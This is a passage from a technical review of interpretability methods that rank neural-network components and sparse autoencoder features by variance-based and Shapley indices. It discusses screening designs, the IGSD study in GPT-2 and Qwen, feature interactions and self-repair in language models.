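| Regression with all pairs, minimum | 137 | 20,101 | 134,225,921 |
| ProxySPEX with $8K\log_2 K$ masks | 512 | about 12,200 | 1,835,008 |

A sequence of methods can give reliable indices for the whole dictionary with a reasonable amount of compute, though no single method does. Suppose we can do 50,000 runs for one prompt, with a one-token score and features from one layer at one token position. The numbers of features kept are illustrative.

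| Stage | Features | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record which features are active | 16,384 → 200 | 1 |
| 2. Compute gradients at 500 random settings of the multipliers | 200 → 120 | 1,500 |
| 3. Flip each feature in 20 random backgrounds | 120 → 32 | 2,420 |
| 4. Test all 168 discarded active features as one group, in 400 states | 168 | 800 |
| 5. Run the full design at $p = 0.5$ with $N = 1{,}024$ | 32 | 34,816 |
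| 6. Repeat it at $p = 0.9$ with $N = 256$ | 32 | 8,704 |
| Total | | 48,241 |

The first stage reduces computation the most. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) likewise checks only the hundreds of features that are active, out of 10,000 to 100,000. This restriction loses nothing when features are removed at only one layer. But if the study covers several layers, removing an early feature can activate a later backup feature that was inactive in the normal run. The list should then also include features that become active in a few dozen randomly ablated runs.

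In the second stage, the researcher discards features, starting with those with the smallest gradient bounds, until the discarded bounds add up to 0.05. The discarded features' joint total index is then at most 0.05 under random multipliers, apart from sampling error. The third stage uses masks, with ten backgrounds at $p = 0.5$ and ten at $p = 0.9$, and keeps features with a large average squared change at either setting. Each background takes one run plus one for each of the 120 features. Fitting a pairwise regression to the 2,048 rows of the two main matrices in stage five then shows which of the 32 features interact, without further runs.

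The second stage is where the plan could most easily go wrong. It is tempting to replace the 500 gradients with a single one at the normal operating point, where every feature has its usual value. But this can discard the very features the study is looking for. With multipliers, a smooth version of the three-feature score is

$$g = m_A + m_B - m_Am_B + 0.5\,m_C$$

The slope for A is $1 - m_B$, which is zero when B has its normal multiplier of 1. The slope for B is zero for the same reason, and the slope for C is 0.5. A screen at the normal operating point would therefore keep C and discard A and B, just as one-at-a-time ablation would. Fel and colleagues mention the same weakness in gradient explanations of image classifiers, where gradients often vanish when the score is near its maximum.

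Averaging over random multipliers avoids this. If each multiplier is uniform between 0 and 1, the gradient bound is 0.49 for A and B, whose true total indices are 0.4, and 0.36 for C, whose true total index is 0.3, so all three features are kept.

Adding a second gradient, taken with every feature removed, takes less compute than using random settings and would also find A and B, since each slope is then 1. But it can't fully replace random settings. Suppose a behaviour needs at least one of A and B and at least one of D and E. With every feature on, each of the four has a backup, so all their slopes are zero. With every feature off, no single feature can restore the behaviour, so the slopes are zero again, and they are nonzero only at settings in between.

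Even random settings can miss large redundant groups. If any one of eleven features is enough to produce a behaviour, each feature matters only when the other ten are off or nearly off, and 500 gradients or 20 backgrounds are unlikely to include such a case. To find these groups, the researcher can look for features with similar decoder directions or similar activity across many texts, and treat each cluster as one variable.

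The fourth stage checks for mistakes in the earlier ones. It draws new states for all the discarded features together, while the retained features are also in random states. If screening had wrongly removed both A and B from the three-feature example, the discarded group would have a total index of 0.75. If it had removed only B, the index would be 0.5. The plan leaves 1,759 runs for splitting such a group and returning its influential members to the study.

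## What variance-based rankings have found inside neural networks

Early studies that ranked parts of a network by explained variance used image classifiers and few variables. With 25 variables, each row of the full design takes only 27 runs, so these studies needed no screening. Researchers later applied the same approach to text classifiers and, in 2026, to whole components of language models. Studies usually support such a ranking by showing that removing the top-ranked parts damages the behaviour faster than removing parts chosen by another method, so the strength of this evidence depends on the other method.

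### Concepts in image and text classifiers

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, rank "concepts", which are directions in a layer's activations, much like SAE features. They collect images that a network assigns to one class, such as "chain saw", including images that it misclassifies. They cut random crops from these images and record each crop's activations at a chosen layer, which gives a matrix $A$ with one row per crop. Non-negative matrix factorisation then approximates $A$ by the product of two smaller matrices with no negative entries:

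$$A \approx U W^{\top}$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction of one concept, and each row of $U$ holds the strengths of the 25 concepts in one crop. People interpret a concept by looking at the crops in which it is strongest. For "chain saw", the concepts seemed to include the engine, the blade, human heads and tree trunks. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) describes concept extraction as a form of dictionary learning, the general problem that an SAE also solves.

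To rank the concepts, the method multiplies each concept's strength by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activation and runs the remaining layers. It then uses Jansen's estimator to estimate each concept's total index for the class score.

Fel and colleagues compared the Sobol ranking with one from TCAV, the existing standard. TCAV, introduced in 2018, scores a concept by the gradient of the class score along the concept's direction. The researchers removed concepts from the rebuilt activation in ranked order, then added them in ranked order in a second test, using 100,000 ImageNet images and five random seeds. The class score changed faster in both tests when they followed the Sobol ranking, and this also held for concepts from three other factorisation methods. The paper shows these results as curves, without summary numbers, and doesn't compare the Sobol ranking with one made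 by removing a single concept at a time.

That comparison would have been informative, because the Sobol ranking can beat a gradient score even when there are no interactions to count. Suppose the layers after the chosen one are linear, and concept $i$ adds $c_i$ to the class logit at full strength. With random multipliers $m_i$, the logit is a constant plus $\sum_i m_i c_i$, so

$$S_i = T_i = \frac{c_i^2}{\sum_j c_j^2}$$

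Removing concept $i$ alone changes the logit by $c_i$, so on any one image the two methods give the same order. The gradient can give a different order because it doesn't depend on how strongly the concept is present. For example, a concept with a slope of 2 and a strength of 0.1 contributes 0.2 to the logit, while one with a slope of 1 and a strength of 1 contributes 1. The gradient score ranks the first concept higher, but its total index is 0.04 and the second's is 0.96.

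This case is common in practice. In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) apply the same Sobol ranking just before the final classifier, which they describe as typically linear. If the classifier is linear and the score is a logit, a concept's total index contains no interactions.

FACE keeps the ranking but changes how the concepts are found. It adds a penalty for any difference between the network's predictions from the original activation and those from the rebuilt one. CRAFT has no such penalty, and its rebuilt activations can lose the behaviour that the ranking is supposed to explain. Bhusal and colleagues found that, of the "train" images a network had classified correctly, only 40% were still classified correctly after CRAFT's reconstruction. For the rest, the index explains the variance of a prediction that the network did not make. With ResNet-34 on ImageNet, FACE raised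 a deletion score from 0.752 to 0.891. This score is higher when accuracy falls faster as the top concepts are removed. For pictures of rabbits, the top concept was the head under CRAFT and the body fur under FACE. Both methods rank by total index, so the difference comes from the dictionary.

*COCKATIEL* (Jourdan, Picard and colleagues, 2023) applies CRAFT's procedure to text. It factorises the last-layer activations of classifiers such as RoBERTa on whole reviews or single sentences, then ranks the resulting concepts by total index. It then hides one word or clause at a time to find which parts of a text express each concept. The method explains why a classifier labelled a film review positive or negative, a much simpler output than a language model's next-token predictions.

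### Shapley values for 17,216 filters

Ghorbani and Zou ranked far more variables than the concept studies, namely the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, a network that sorts photographs into ImageNet's categories. They used Shapley values to divide the network's accuracy among the filters, whereas CRAFT divides variance. To remove a filter, they fixed its output at its average over a set of images. They estimated the Shapley values on half of the ImageNet validation images and tested the ranking on the other half.

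Removing the top 10 filters lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%, and removing the top 30 lowered it to chance level. Removing 20 random filters had no effect. With filters ranked by conductance, a gradient-based measure, it took about twice as many removals to do similar damage. The estimates took about 45 million forward passes, each on a batch of 128 images, and 21 hours on 100 machines.

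In a second experiment, Ghorbani and Zou compared the Shapley ranking with one-at-a-time ablation. They looked for filters that mattered to one class but not to overall accuracy, using four classes (carousel, zebra, police van and dumbbell). Removing the filters with the highest Shapley values lowered accuracy on the class more effectively than removing those with the largest individual ablation effects. This is better evidence for averaging over many combinations than the comparison with TCAV, because both rankings here come from removing filters and measuring the same accuracy.

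Ghorbani and Zou also used the ranking to repair networks. A smaller network that classified faces by gender was right for only 54.7% of Black women. Removing the filters that lowered accuracy most on a balanced set of faces raised this to 81.9%, and raised average accuracy from 84.9% to 91.7%. Choosing filters by conductance raised the average to only 88.7%, and took 105 removals, many more than the Shapley ranking needed. In Inception-v3, removing 16 filters cut the success rate of an attack that used altered images from nearly 100% to 0.1%, although accuracy on ordinary images fell from 74% to 67%. They warn that a new attack designed for the repaired network would still work.

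Redundant filters probably still get too little credit. Inception-v3 fails once about a tenth of its filters are gone, so most removal sequences stopped before the 1,500th filter, and any filter later in the order got no credit. Suppose removing a filter lowers accuracy only if its one backup is already gone. Over the first 1,500 removals, the backup is already gone about 4% of the time on average, so the filter gets about 4% of the credit of an equally influential filter with no backup. In the three-feature example, each of the two redundant features got as much credit as the third because its backup was already gone in half of the orders, but Inception-v3 usually fails before both a filter and its backup have been removed.

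Another result fits this explanation. Ghorbani and Zou retrained the smaller network with dropout, which switches off random filters during training and so encourages redundancy. The retrained network's filters had Shapley values closer to zero, and its performance fell less when the top filters were removed. Removing the top 30 still destroyed its performance.

### Swapping and zeroing components in language models

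In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) use Sobol-style indices to rank components of language models, a method they call Interchange-Group Sobol Decomposition (IGSD). Its variables, called groups, are whole attention layers and MLP layers. There are two groups per transformer layer, so GPT-2 small has 24 groups in 12 layers and Qwen2.5-1.5B has 56 in 28.

The method intervenes on what a group adds to the residual stream at the last position of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer. The score $g$ is the logit difference between the correct answer and a foil. For each prompt, the procedure is:

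1. Run the model normally and record $g$.
2. Choose a donor prompt from the ten most similar ones. Similarity depends on the normal score and on how much each layer contributes directly to the logits.
3. Replace one group's output with the same group's output on the donor prompt, let the later layers recompute, and record the new score $g_{\text{swap}}$.
4. Restore the group, replace its output with zeros, and record $g_{\text{zero}}$.
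5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every other group.

The two indices for a group are

$$T_{\text{swap}} = \frac{E\big[(g - g_{\text{swap}})^2\big]}{2\,\text{Var}(g)}, \qquad T_{\text{zero}} = \frac{E\big[(g - g_{\text{zero}})^2\big]}{2\,\text{Var}(g)}$$

where the averages and the variance are over prompts. The numerators have the same form as in Jansen's formula for the total index.

The signed difference $\delta = T_{\text{swap}} - T_{\text{zero}}$ is meant to separate two reasons a group might matter. If $\delta$ is positive, replacing the group's output with its output from another prompt disrupts the answer more than setting it to zero does, and Guo and colleagues call the group a content channel. If $\delta$ is negative, they call the group a substrate, meaning that later computation needs some output from the group but depends less on what that output is.

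If a group adds 1 to the score on every prompt, swapping changes nothing and zeroing lowers the score by 1, so $\delta$ is negative. If the group instead adds 1 on half of the prompts and subtracts 1 on the other half, zeroing always changes the score by 1, for an average squared change of 1. Swapping with a random donor changes the score by 2 half the time and doesn't change it otherwise, for an average squared change of 2, so $\delta$ is positive.

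A true total index cannot exceed 1. Guo and colleagues therefore treat a value above 1, for either index, as a warning that the replacement activations may be off-manifold or the estimate may be unstable, and they exclude that group from their interpretation. This happened for 3 of the 72 combinations of group and task in GPT-2 small, all in the first layer. In one of these cases, swapping the first MLP layer's output moved the correct word from 1st place in the model's predictions to 3,408th, and words from the donor prompt took several of the top places.

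A value below 1 is much less informative. On another task, Guo and colleagues replaced the first MLP layer's output with Gaussian noise. The index was only 0.101, even though such noise is unlikely to resemble anything the layer produces.

### Results on three tasks

The experiments used 500 pairs of prompts for each of three tasks. In factual recall, the model completes statements such as "Yahoo! Tech is owned by". In indirect object identification, it names the person who receives something in a sentence about two people. In induction, it continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the prompt. Repeats of the factual recall experiment used three random seeds for GPT-2 small and two for Qwen.

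On factual recall, IGSD ranked GPT-2's first MLP layer 1st of the 24 groups, with a swap index of 0.181. Three standard methods ranked it much lower:

| Method | What it measures | Rank of the first MLP layer |
|---|---|---|
| IGSD swap index | Average squared change after a swap | 1 |
| Zero ablation | Average drop after zeroing | 9 |
| Direct logit attribution | What the layer adds straight to the answer's logit | 11 |
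| AtP* | Gradient estimate of the effect of patching | 13 |

The first MLP layer ranked first with all three seeds, and its sensitivity index was three to four times the next highest. According to the main text, the top three groups were identical across seeds, but in the appendix the second and third places change. In the Yahoo example, replacing the first MLP layer's output with its output for the prompt "Cologne Carnival can be found in" moved "Yahoo" from 1st to 95th among the model's predictions.

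To find out what the first MLP layer passes on, Guo and colleagues varied what the donor had in common with the original prompt, using 141 pairs of each kind. The layer's index was 0.214 when the two prompts differed in both subject and relation, 0.172 when they shared a subject, and 0.081 when they shared a relation, such as "is a citizen of". The index of attention layer 9, counting from 0, fell from 0.067 to 0.014 when the prompts shared a subject but hardly changed when they shared a relation. The first MLP layer therefore seems to pass on mainly the relation, and attention layer 9 mainly the subject.

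The result for attention layer 9 agrees with earlier research. Repeating the swaps for the 36 individual heads in attention layers 9 to 11 ranked head 8 of layer 9 first, and other researchers had already identified that head as retrieving facts. The first MLP layer's high rank is the new claim. Another experiment helps explain why direct logit attribution misses it. Holding the late layers' outputs at their normal values while swapping the first MLP layer's output removed 82% of the average squared change in the score. Most of the layer's effect therefore depends on what later layers do with its output, which direct logit attribution ignores.

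The order reverses on indirect object identification, where $\delta$ is +0.446 for attention layer 9 and −0.122 for the first MLP layer. The same MLP layer has a $\delta$ of +0.103 on factual recall. Direct logit attribution and AtP* also rank attention layer 9 near the top on indirect object identification, so the disagreement between methods depends on the task. A component's rank, and even the sign of its $\delta$, is specific to the behaviour and prompts tested.

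The Qwen results only partly support this. The group with the highest swap index is again in the first layer, but it is the attention layer, and its $\delta$ is strongly negative, which makes it a substrate rather than a content channel by the paper's definition. The first MLP layer is also in Qwen's top three, with a positive $\delta$ and a swap index 5.37 times its zero index. The first layer is therefore influential on factual recall in both models, but the top-ranked component plays a different role in each.

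### Why the first MLP layer moves up

Three features of IGSD could explain why it ranks the first MLP layer higher than zero ablation does: it swaps outputs, squares the changes, and accounts for interactions. The paper's results can be used to separate these explanations.

Squaring alone appears to be enough. The zero-ablation ranking, as the paper defines it for a later test, averages signed drops in score, so drops and rises on different prompts cancel out, which squared changes can't do. Squaring also gives more weight to a few large changes, and this layer's effects are very uneven. Its swap index is 0.93 for prompts about ownership, including the Yahoo example, but at most 0.10 for half of the 22 relations that Guo and colleagues examined separately.

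The table gives the average squared change, expressed in the form of the index, for six kinds of replacement on factual recall. The last two rows come from a repeat of the experiment, in which the values for matched donors were 0.170 and 0.038. The zero values follow from the reported differences.

| Replacement for the group's output | First MLP layer | Attention layer 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched donor | 0.181 | 0.044 |
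| Random donor from the same task | 0.202 | 0.048 |
| Donor from indirect object identification | 0.196 | 0.083 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.101 | 0.033 |
| Average output over the dataset | 0.103 | 0.027 |
| Zeros | 0.078 | 0.009 |

The first MLP layer also ranks 1st of the 24 groups under mean ablation, with attention layer 9 second. It must rank 1st by the zero index too, because its zero index is 0.078 and every other group's is at most about 0.05. That limit follows from the swap indices: the second-highest is 0.044, and no group's zero index on this task exceeds its swap index by more than 0.007. So scoring the same zero ablations by squared change is enough to move the layer from 9th to 1st, without any swapping.

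Swapping does more than double the layer's index, from 0.078 to 0.181, but a difference of about this size is expected. In the earlier example of a group that adds or subtracts 1, swapping doubled the average squared change because it removed one varying contribution and inserted another. The paper's theoretical model gives the same factor. If $C$ is the variance that a group's changing output contributes to the score and $N$ is the square of its constant contribution, then, apart from error terms,

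$$T_{\text{swap}} = \frac{C}{\text{Var}(g)}, \qquad T_{\text{zero}} = \frac{C+N}{2\,\text{Var}(g)}$$

The ratio of the two is at most 2, and it reaches 2 when the constant part is zero. The measured ratios of 2.31 in GPT-2 and 5.37 in Qwen exceed that limit, so the error terms can't be negligible for these layers.

The same reasoning weakens one of the paper's robustness checks. Guo and colleagues repeated the comparison using mean ablation instead of zeroing and again found positive differences for the first MLP layer and attention layer 9. But mean ablation keeps the constant part, so under their model the swap index should be exactly twice the mean-ablation index for every group. The difference would then always be positive, so it can't identify content channels. The measured ratios of the swap index to the mean-ablation index are about 1.7 for the first MLP layer and 1.4 for attention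 layer 9.

The experiment with shared subjects and relations is better evidence that content matters, because it compares swaps only with other swaps. Otherwise, the choice of donor within the task makes little difference. The first MLP layer's index stayed between 0.12 and 0.19 as the choice widened from the single nearest prompt to any prompt.

Interactions between components are unlikely to explain the layer's rise, because IGSD never changes two groups in the same run. When it swaps one group, earlier groups keep their normal outputs and later groups respond as they usually would. If two groups carry the same information on every prompt and either is enough, zeroing one, as in one-at-a-time ablation, changes nothing. Swapping one may still lower the score if the donor's output conflicts with the information from the other group. A swap can reveal some redundancy, but how much depends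 on the donor, and the score doesn't count interactions. If a backup is active on only some prompts, the average over prompts includes part of its effect.

Guo and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the gap between their index and a true total index, which assumes independent inputs. The bound is the sum of two error terms, one for dependence between groups and one for how far a real swap departs from an ideal redraw. Matching donors more closely reduces only the second term. Guo and colleagues tested the bound on a small simulated network with two groups, but real networks have far more groups, and later groups depend on earlier ones by design.

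A direct test would have taken fewer runs. Measuring both indices for 24 groups on 500 pairs takes 24,000 altered runs. The standard design from the previous section, which randomly swaps each group or leaves it alone, takes 13,000 runs for 24 groups and 500 rows. It would also include states in which a backup is missing. But mixing swapped and normal outputs in one run could produce off-manifold activations, so the design would need a check for these.

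### Keeping only the top-ranked groups

Guo and colleagues also tested whether the ranking identifies groups that can produce the behaviour by themselves. They kept the top $K$ groups, zeroed all the others at the answer position, and measured factual recall accuracy and the share of the normal logit difference that remained. GPT-2 small's normal accuracy on these prompts is 91.2%. Each cell gives accuracy, followed by the remaining share of the logit difference.

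| Ranking | Top 2 kept | Top 4 kept | Top 8 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap index | 70.0%, 78.5% | 75.4%, 50.2% | 81.6%, 76.4% |
| Zero ablation (average drop) | 57.4%, 26.4% | 78.0%, 44.9% | 81.4%, 63.6% |
| Size of the group's output | 64.2%, 37.6% | 64.2%, 36.0% | 81.4%, 63.6% |
| Random choice | 59.5%, 26.7% | 63.1%, 35.6% | 67.7%, 40.0% |

With two groups, the swap ranking keeps the first MLP layer and attention layer 9. Its accuracy is 12.6 percentage points higher than the zero-ablation ranking's, with a 95% interval from 6.6 to 18.6. The zero-ablation ranking is a weak baseline here, though, because it does slightly worse than choosing two groups at random. With four groups, the zero-ablation ranking is more accurate. With eight, the two have almost the same accuracy, but the swap ranking preserves more of the logit difference.

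Part of the advantage may again come from squaring, because this zero-ablation ranking uses the average drop. Guo and colleagues did not test a selection based on $T_{\text{zero}}$, which would also have ranked the first MLP layer highest.

The second figures in the swap row show why a ranking of single groups is a poor guide to choosing a set. Keeping four groups on instead of two lowers the remaining logit difference from 78.5% to 50.2%, so the two added groups make the result worse when the other 20 are off. Both ranked highly when everything else in the model was working. Guo and colleagues note that the test may remove an essential early group, such as the first attention layer.

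They also present the test as a way to shrink the model, since removing all but the top eight groups would delete 43.6% of its parameters. But the test zeroes groups only at the answer position. Every group still runs at earlier positions, and the remaining attention layers can use the results. Deleting the parameters would remove those earlier computations too, so the 81.6% accuracy doesn't apply to a model without those parameters.

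### Features from sparse autoencoders

No published study appears to have estimated total Sobol indices over the dictionary of an SAE in a language model. Ma and colleagues measured interactions among SAE features, but only 16 per prompt. Butler and colleagues' ProxySPEX produces scores that convert to total indices, but they applied the method to parts of the input and to attention heads.

Work on whole dictionaries uses quicker scores. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) looks for influential features among 425,984 features, from one SAE after each of a Gemma model's 26 layers. It compares each prompt with a corrupted version and gives an attribution score to every feature whose value differs, about 10,700 to 31,100 per example. A full variance-based design with 1,000 rows would take 11 to 31 million runs per example for that many features. The attribution scores estimate each feature's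 effect separately, so they have the same difficulty with redundancy as one-at-a-time ablation.

Any such ranking would also leave out part of the activation. On the paper's task prompts, the SAEs left 6% to 53% of the activation variance unexplained, depending on the layer. The paper holds this unexplained part fixed, which keeps the model's normal output intact but prevents that part from being scored.

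IGSD's results for components don't carry over directly to SAE features, because most features are off on most prompts. Suppose a feature is active on a fraction $q$ of prompts and adds the same amount to the score whenever it is active. Zeroing it changes the score on a fraction $q$ of prompts. Swapping it with a random donor changes the score when the feature is active on exactly one of the two prompts, which has probability $2q(1-q)$. For a feature active on 1% of prompts, these values are 1% and 1.98%. The swap index is therefore nearly twice the zero index for any rare feature of this kind, and $\delta$ is positive whatever the feature represents. A study of SAE features could still use swaps to get realistic values, but the sign of $\delta$ would not separate content from substrate.

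## How strongly features in language models interact

A variance-based study takes thousands of runs, compared with a few dozen for one-at-a-time ablation. The extra runs are worthwhile only if interactions are large enough to change the ranking. The evidence so far is mixed. Features active together in the same late layer interact little, but components in different layers often interact strongly, because removing an earlier component changes how later ones behave.

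### The additivity residual

The most direct measurement comes from Ma and colleagues, who switched the 16 most active SAE features on each prompt on and off in random combinations. They asked how well the features' separate effects predict the score of a combination. Let $a_1$ be the best prediction of this kind, made of a constant plus a fixed amount for each feature that is on. The additivity residual is the share of variance that it misses:

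$$\text{SAR}_1 = \frac{E\big[(g - a_1)^2\big]}{\text{Var}(g)}$$

$\text{SAR}_2$ is the same quantity for a prediction that also includes an amount for every pair of features that are on together. Ma and colleagues prove that, if the features are on or off independently, the residual is a sum of Sobol shares:

$$\text{SAR}_r = \sum_{|u| > r} S_u$$

The sum runs over all sets of more than $r$ features. The proof uses the fact that the Sobol terms are orthogonal. The best additive prediction consists of the constant and the single-feature terms, so the error consists of all the other terms. $\text{SAR}_1$ is therefore 1 minus the sum of the first-order indices. For the earlier score $(A \text{ or } B) + 0.5\,C$ at $p = 0.5$, $\text{SAR}_1$ is 0.25 and $\text{SAR}_2$ is 0.

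The same regression gives total indices. If each feature is on half the time and coded as $\pm 1$, with coefficient $c_i$ for feature $i$ and $c_{ij}$ for a pair, then

$$T_i \approx \frac{c_i^2 + \sum_{j \ne i} c_{ij}^2}{\text{Var}(g)}$$

Apart from estimation error, this is too low by at most $\text{SAR}_2$. Ma and colleagues don't report total indices, but one could compute these indices from their data without further runs.

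The residual also limits how far interactions can reorder the features. A feature's total index exceeds its first-order index by at most $\text{SAR}_1$, so two features whose first-order indices differ by more than that rank in the same order by either index. With 16 features, the average first-order index is about 0.06, so a residual of 0.05 can change the order of features with similar first-order indices but not of those with very different ones.

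A second theorem limits how badly the best prediction of order $r$ can misorder coalitions. For two random coalitions, the error is the squared difference between their true scores if the prediction puts them in the wrong order, and zero otherwise. The average error, divided by $2\,\text{Var}(g)$, is at most $\text{SAR}_r$.

### Features that are already active

The main experiments cover six behaviours in each of Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The behaviours include copying a name, making a verb agree with its subject and recalling a fact. The score is a logit or a difference between logits. For each prompt, Ma and colleagues ran 384 random coalitions at $p = 0.5$, fitted the predictions to 256 and tested them on the other 128.

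The median $\text{SAR}_1$ was between 0.015 and 0.082 in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour, so separate effects explained more than 90% of the variance on a typical prompt. With separate effects alone, the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores on the test coalitions, which the paper calls rank fidelity, averaged 0.978. Adding pairs raised the average to 0.996, and rank fidelity improved in every combination. Picking the coalition with the highest predicted score lost 2.7% of the score's range with separate effects and 0.5% with pairs.

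Most of the interaction seems to be between pairs of features. When Ma and colleagues replaced the 120 pair terms with 120 randomly chosen triple terms, predictions were worse in all 18 combinations. The residual measured after fitting pairs is also an overestimate, because estimating 137 coefficients from 256 runs adds fitting error that should roughly double it.

SAE features interact less than other directions in the same space. Ma and colleagues rotated the 16 contributions into 16 new vectors with the same span and sum, then switched those on and off instead. The SAE features had the lower median residual in all 18 comparisons. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral, the median was 0.022 for the SAE features and 0.120 for the rotated vectors, but for number comparison in the same model the medians were 0.065 and 0.066. Good reconstruction does not guarantee weak interactions, since reconstruction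 error was a poor guide to how often additive predictions failed across six SAEs for one layer of Gemma 3 1B.

The low residuals come from fairly late layers. At the earliest layers tested for copying, factual recall and indirect object identification, the median residual was between 0.11 and 0.28. The median fell with depth in eight of nine comparisons. The exception was copying in Llama, where it rose from 0.20 to 0.26. The median also fell with depth for the rotated vectors, which suggests that the decline is partly due to less computation remaining after later layers. Residuals also grow with the number of features. For number comparison in Gemma 3 1B, the median rose from 0.046 with 6 features to 0.087 with 20.

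### Why small residuals do not settle the matter

High rank fidelity supports additive models fitted to random coalitions, but it does not necessarily support one-at-a-time ablation. An additive model estimates each feature's average effect over many states of the other features, whereas ablation measures the effect only with all the others on. Ma and colleagues tested the ordering of coalitions and did not compare the feature rankings that the two methods produce.

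The two can differ greatly even when interactions explain little variance. Suppose 16 equally important features have equal interactions between all 120 pairs, and the score saturates, so each feature adds less when more of the others are on. Let interactions account for 5% of the variance and set the variance to 1. Each feature's coefficient is then $c = \sqrt{0.95/16} = 0.244$ and each pair's is $-d$, with $d = \sqrt{0.05/120} = 0.0204$. Removing one feature lowers the score by $2c = 0.487$ on average, but from the intact model the change is

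$$2(c - 15d) = -0.125$$

Ablating any one of the 16 features raises the score slightly, because the score peaks when about 14 are on. One-at-a-time ablation would therefore make every feature look mildly harmful. Each interaction is tiny, but ablating a feature from the intact model adds up its interactions with the other 15, which all have the same sign. If the signs were mixed, the interactions would largely cancel. The paper doesn't report how often a feature's interactions share a sign, so its results don't show how common this problem is.

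The intact model may be a harder case than the fidelity figures suggest. Averaged over the 18 combinations, the additive model wrongly predicted whether a coalition would score above or below the intact model about 9% of the time. Adding pairwise terms reduced this to about 5%.

### Directions that a researcher adds

Interactions were much larger when Ma and colleagues added directions to the model instead of removing active features. They tested 1,024 combinations of 16 published steering directions for Llama 3.1 8B on 1,400 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, keeping each direction's strength fixed.

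| | 16 active features | 16 steering directions |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Remove from one layer and token position | Add, one in each of 16 layers |
| Score | Logit or logit difference | Share of questions answered correctly |
| Residual with separate effects | 0.015 to 0.082 | 0.642 |
| Rank fidelity with separate effects | 0.978 | 0.587 |
| Rank fidelity with pairs | 0.996 | 0.779 |

The separate effects of the 16 directions explain only about a third of the variance in accuracy, so measuring the directions one at a time is a poor guide to what they do together. The number of directions is not the main reason, because with only 6 of them the unexplained share of the variance was already 0.26, compared with 0.02 to 0.06 for 6 active features in Gemma 3 1B.

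Adding directions may not be the only cause, because the columns differ in three ways. Directions in different layers can affect one another, since a later one acts on an activation that earlier ones have altered. Accuracy also has a threshold for each question, which can create interactions absent from the logits. An experiment that removed and added directions at the same layer, with the same score, would separate these explanations.

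Modelling pairs of features doesn't always help. It raised rank fidelity from 0.317 to 0.713 in chemistry but lowered it from 0.506 to 0.416 in law. Both fits used 512 combinations, and the accuracy for a single subject comes from only 100 questions.

### Self-repair

Components in different layers can respond to one another's removal, but features at the same layer and token position cannot, because none of them is computed from the others. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers ablated one attention layer, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, so the compensation cannot simply result from training with parts of the network missing.

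*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) looked for the same effect in single attention heads on ordinary text. It compared what a head adds directly to the correct token's logit with the change in that logit when the head's output is replaced. If a head contributes 0.5 and the logit drops by only 0.2, later computation has repaired 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed this repair. It was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens, sometimes exceeding the head's original contribution.

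Part of the repair needs no backup component. LayerNorm, the step that rescales the residual stream to a standard size, divides by a factor $S$ that usually shrinks to a smaller value $S'$ when a head is removed. If no other component responds, the change in the correct logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct contribution. With a logit of 15, a lost contribution of 0.5 and a ratio of 1.02, the drop is 0.21, so a 2% change in scale hides more than half of the loss. The same rescaling would change a logit difference of 3 by only 0.06, which is another reason to prefer that score. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to LayerNorm. For one head they examined, the ratio exceeded 1 on every token after zero ablation and on 91% of tokens after replacement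 with an output from other text.

The best-documented backup heads are in GPT-2 small, on the indirect object identification task. Three "name mover" heads copy the correct name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three lowers the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of eight known backup heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

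Single ablations hardly reveal these backups. Gong and colleagues measured how often a method ranks a random backup above a random other head, where guessing would give 50%. Single ablation scored 60%. Their method ablates each candidate once with the name movers present and once with them removed, then ranks candidates by how much their effect grows. It scored 94% and takes only about twice as many runs as single ablation. However, the researcher must already know which heads to remove. With other sets of three heads removed instead, whose loss did similar damage, the method scored about 40%, worse than guessing.

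The method's results outside this circuit are weaker. Gong and colleagues compared its ranking with a direct measure of repair in 12 cases. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of them, but the average was only 0.12. On eight other models, the heads the method selected explained induction better than random heads did, but they explained it better than the model's next-strongest induction heads on only five.

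### Removing a component and restoring it

A component's apparent importance can depend heavily on whether the researcher removes it from a normal run or restores it in a damaged one. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the two measurements differ by an interaction between the component and the rest of the model. Writing M for the component, it is

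$$g(\text{normal}) - g(\text{only M normal}) - g(\text{only M replaced}) + g(\text{all replaced})$$

This is the earlier four-run formula, with the rest of the model as the second variable. For the strongest name mover in GPT-2 small, restoring the head raises the logit difference by 2.58, but replacing its output in a normal run lowers it by only 0.29. Because of the interaction of −2.28, removal misses almost 90% of the effect measured by restoration, and the head ranks 1st of 144 by restoration but 12th by removal. Restoration also misses some effects. It gives near-zero scores to heads that detect the repeated name, because these matter only when the rest of the circuit is working.

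The size of the interaction depends on how much the intervention changes the model's activations. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that it is at most the product of three quantities: how far the component's output moves, how far the rest of the activation moves, and how sharply the later computation curves. For subject–verb agreement, where the two prompts differ in one word, removing and restoring heads gave almost identical rankings, with a correlation of 0.996. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 medium, where the prompts differ more, the correlation was as low as 0.15.

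The effect of ablating some heads can even change sign depending on whether others have been ablated. In GPT-2 small, replacing the outputs of the 118 heads outside the known circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit's outputs have already been replaced. A single ablation effect therefore can't describe the influence of those 118 heads.

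### Counterweights

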